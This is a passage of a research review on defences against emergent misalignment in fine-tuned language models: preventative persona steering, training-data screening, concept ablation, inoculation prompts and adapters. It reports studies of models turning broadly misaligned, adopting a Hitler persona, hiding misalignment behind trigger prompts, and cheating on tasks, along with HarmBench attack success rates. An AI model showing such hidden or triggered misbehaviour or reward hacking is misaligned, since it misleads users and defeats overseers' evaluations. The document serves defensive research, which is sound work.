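Experiments support the less obvious rows of the table. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction. This steering raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, while random directions of matched size left it at or below 24%. The result held across three training runs. Using this steering as a defence would therefore have made the model more misaligned.

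They also found that steering towards the direction during training could not make a model acquire the misalignment. They take this as a sign that misalignment depends more on the structure of the weight changes than on movement along a direction. But the same result also follows from the constant-shift argument, because when the shift is supplied from outside, the model's weights don't have to change to produce it.

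### Does fine-tuning really add a constant shift?

Fine-tuning sometimes moves activations along a single line, at least approximately. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, after which the model could report that it was risk-seeking. They trained a LoRA adapter at a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was moving activations along the same line whatever the text.

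Averaging the added vectors gave a steering vector that reproduced some of the adapter's effect, though less reliably. Vectors trained directly worked as well as the adapters or better on most tasks. In one task, retraining with a different random seed gave vectors pointing in quite different directions, which fits the idea that many vectors can lower the loss equally well. However, the adapters covered only one layer, and ordinary fine-tuning changes many.

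The *gateway hypothesis* explains why one shift could have such broad effects. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that control access to many behaviours already encoded in the weights. For example, models trained on insecure code have suggested inviting Hitler to dinner, which the code examples can't plausibly have taught them. On this view, the model could already produce such malicious answers, and moving along one direction is an efficient way to fit the code but also makes those answers accessible.

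They cite the finding that steering along these directions works in the middle layers but has almost no effect in the late ones. This suggests that the directions act as an early switch, but any abstract feature whose effects take several layers to compute would show the same pattern.

Fine-tuning doesn't always move activations mainly along the direction a defence targets. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code in two ways. With LoRA adapters, 3.4% of answers were broadly misaligned. Updating all the weights on the same data gave 0.3%, and the activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction v. Even with the adapters, the change in activations had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.17 with v, so at most about 3% of its squared length lay along v. A small component can strongly affect behaviour, but a constant shift along v doesn't fully describe what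 the model learned.

### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called *preventative steering*. They extract a persona vector v from the original model and add αv to the activations on every forward pass of fine-tuning. After training, they use the model without adding αv.

They tested this on datasets that made models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Some of these datasets looked fairly innocuous, such as one of wrong answers to maths problems, which raised all three traits. Subtracting the vector after training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering kept the traits low and largely avoided this loss.

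In the post *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) measure the difference on a more ordinary task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with 20 training conversations per fact. A new fact looks much like a made-up one to a model, so learning new facts could also teach it to make things up. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination.

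Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79% and preserved the MMLU score. The remaining 14-point loss in accuracy may mean that stating a recent fact depends partly on the tendency to assert uncertain things that the vector supplied during training.

A developer will often not know whether a dataset teaches a bad trait, so Chen and Arditi also applied the method to harmless data: correct medical answers and the model's own answers. MMLU scores hardly changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, as in the row of the table where the developer adds too much. Adding too much changes the model in a way that the data did not call for. That change looks welcome for these two traits, but it could be harmful for a trait such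 as caution.

Preventative steering doesn't need a detector, because it adds the same vector at every token during fine-tuning. Steering on every input at run time caused many needless refusals. With preventative steering, the deployed model runs without steering, so the developer has less need to be selective about which inputs to steer.

### Screening the training data

Reading becomes useful before training starts. Chen and colleagues estimate how far a dataset will push a model along v by comparing the dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts:

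projection difference = average of (a_data − a_model)·v

Here a_data is the mean activation over the dataset's answer, a_model is the mean activation over the model's own answer, and v has length one. The projection difference subtracts the model's own score because fine-tuning only has to make up the difference. If a model's answers already flatter users as much as the dataset's answers do, training on that dataset should change it little. The projection difference therefore amounts to a rough estimate of α.

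The measure predicted quite well which datasets would raise which trait, and it also worked on real conversations with chatbots. Models that Chen and colleagues trained on the examples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and models trained on low-scoring examples usually showed less. This remained true after a language model had filtered out examples that openly showed the trait. That is better evidence of readability than most studies of persona vectors offer, because the activations contained information that the filter had missed.

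Screening data requires only a readable direction, which can be a correlate with no effect on behaviour, provided that the correlation holds in the new data. Checking a model after training, by measuring how far its average activations have moved along v, has the same requirement. A developer with only a readable direction can therefore drop the worst examples or reject the finished model, but needs another way to train safely on data they want to keep.

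A screen can also test writing directly, by checking whether pushing the activations along v changes the training loss. If it does not, preventative steering along v will not help on that dataset. Drake and Eberstadt used a related measure of how much the persona direction mattered to the loss, and it correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much broad misalignment they caused. Guessing would produce the right order one time in 24, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

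### Side effects on refusal

MMLU is a poor measure of safety, and a persona vector may overlap with the directions that control refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of preventative steering on safety in three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, at strengths 0 and 3.

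| Model | Hallucination vector, strength 0 → 3 | Sycophancy vector, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer, as measured by attack success. Most of the change came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. They scored at least 70% even at strength 3, so the vector changed refusal far more than the trait it was meant to control. In Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose.

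A likely reason is that training on the hallucination data had itself damaged refusal. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data. A model that learns to answer every question, including ones it can't answer, may also learn to answer harmful ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this damage, but they did not run the attacks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering only restored refusal or made the models refuse more than the originals did.

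For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and varied in direction across benchmarks. In Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench score did not change and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, a slight improvement, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, results were slightly worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

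In every series of strengths, coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points. A developer who checked only those two measures would have missed an 85-point change in attack success.

Differences in method and data may explain why Tang and colleagues saw only a weak effect on hallucination, while Chen and Arditi removed the increase completely at strength 1.25. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, and their data taught true facts. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and used data designed to produce the trait, which had raised it to between 89 and 100%. Their strongest push may have been smaller than the shift needed to fit the data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison, also with steering at a single layer, in which strength 5 worked better than strength 1.

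### Removing the direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed the opposite approach, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which makes the unwanted direction unavailable during training. Riché and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once without protection and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of the change with principal component analysis, or find the SAE latents involved.
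3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each candidate most, and select the candidates that match the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while ablating the selected directions on every forward pass, and stop ablating after training.

Ablating the direction v during fine-tuning prevents shifts along v from changing the loss, so training does not favour learning them. If P deletes the component of an activation h along v, then P(h + αv) = Ph for every α. Drake and Eberstadt report that concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

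The third step chooses directions by reading the texts that activate them, but Arad and colleagues found that such texts can be a poor guide to what an SAE latent does. CAFT is partly protected because its candidate directions come from changes that fine-tuning made. Still, a direction can change during training without causing the bad behaviour, and ablating it would then not prevent that behaviour.

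Preventative steering supplies the trait during fine-tuning, so the model does not need to learn it to fit the training data. With ablation, the model can still lower its loss by learning to produce bad answers through another direction, so the developer has to find and block every direction that could produce them.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises activity in misalignment-linked SAE latents during fine-tuning. The method suppressed misalignment well for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. This may be because the chosen latents didn't cover every relevant direction, or because their meaning changed as the model did.

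Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing persona directions throughout training. These directions overlapped considerably with the Assistant Axis, so removing them might have worked by disturbing the assistant persona. Nadaf then took the overlap out of these directions and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still zero.

The directions had to be removed from the activations. When Nadaf instead stopped the weights from being updated along them, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. One possible reason is that a layer can write along another direction u, which later layers convert into v. Blocking weight updates along v does not stop a layer from writing along u, but ablating v from the activations removes it wherever it came from. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices.

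Riché and colleagues ran nine tests, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than preventative steering. They took CAFT's directions from a different source than the original method does, so this is not quite a test of the method as published.

### Supplying the trait with a prompt

A defence that only needs to supply the trait during training can do so without knowing v. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and leaves it out after training. The instruction makes the bad answers more probable under the model, so training on them changes the model less.

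In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training data, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The instruction about malice greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt tested the method themselves, the rate fell from 4.75% to zero.

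The method requires a prompt that brings out the trait. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention the flawed code gave no protection. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Alice then inoculated it against writing in capitals. The same prompt had not worked before the model learned the association.

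Preventing a trait doesn't depend on identifying a direction. An inoculation prompt probably shifts the activations much as a steering vector does, but the model produces the shift itself and can adapt it to each input. The developer only has to recognise the trait and describe it. This is a weaker requirement than having a writable direction, and a more practical one for a company that can fine-tune a model through an interface but can't see its activations. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, and Riché and colleagues cite a reduction of 75 to 90% in the misalignment that came from learning to cheat on tasks.

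### Supplying the trait with an adapter

Prompts can't elicit some traits, because the model refuses, lacks the ability or doesn't follow instructions. Riché and colleagues designed *inoculation adapters* for these cases. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the real task with the first still attached. They deploy the model with only the second adapter. The trait has to be trainable, but the method doesn't require a prompt that elicits it or a known direction for it.

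They tested three traits that prompts could not bring out: writing in an invented cipher, hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, and sycophancy in a base model. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Inoculation adapters worked on all three traits, and preventative steering worked on two. The elicitation problem also affected preventative steering, because the standard procedure for computing its vectors needs answers that show the trait. No examples for these traits met the procedure's rules, so they had to relax the rules to get a vector.

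Attaching a frozen adapter of the same size with random weights gave no protection, so the adapter's content matters. However, an adapter trained on an unrelated set of prompts worked about as well as one trained on the task's own prompts.

On average across all nine tests, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait most but also reduced how much the model learned of the wanted one. Two versions that learn when to apply the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are wide, so it is uncertain how much better any of these methods is than preventative steering.

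### Misalignment behind triggers

A model can pass ordinary tests after one of these treatments and still be misaligned in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. In a model trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced misalignment, but it was still about ten times as common with the same kind of prompt as without it.

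Inoculation prompting left stranger triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona at substantial rates. In models inoculated against insecure code, a prompt to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers, which it did not do in the original model.

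The constant-shift argument doesn't predict this. If the prompt supplied the whole shift, the model would learn nothing and respond to other prompts as the original model does. A likely explanation is that the prompt supplies only part of the shift, and the model learns to produce the rest in response to features of the prompt, such as its wording or form. Similar prompts then bring out what it learned.

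A training method that adds no text to the prompt should leave fewer triggers of this kind. In three tests by Riché and colleagues, inoculation prompting led to bad behaviour under prompts that negated the original instruction or shared a keyword with it. They found no new triggers with the basic inoculation adapter, but the versions that learn when to apply the adapter added some weaker ones. Preventative steering has the same advantage in principle. With any of these methods, though, cues in the training data, such as the Python format, could still become triggers.

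Readable activations may help to find triggers before release. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment from five datasets. The 7B model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt. They then tried many other prompts and compared the activations just before each answer with the average activations from training.

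Answers were more misaligned when the activations were more similar. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, text similarity did not help predict the behaviour, while activation similarity gave correlations of at least 0.90. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation, which somewhat inflates these figures, and they did not test whether changing the activations would stop the behaviour. The method ranks prompts that a developer has already thought of, so it could still miss an unexpected trigger.
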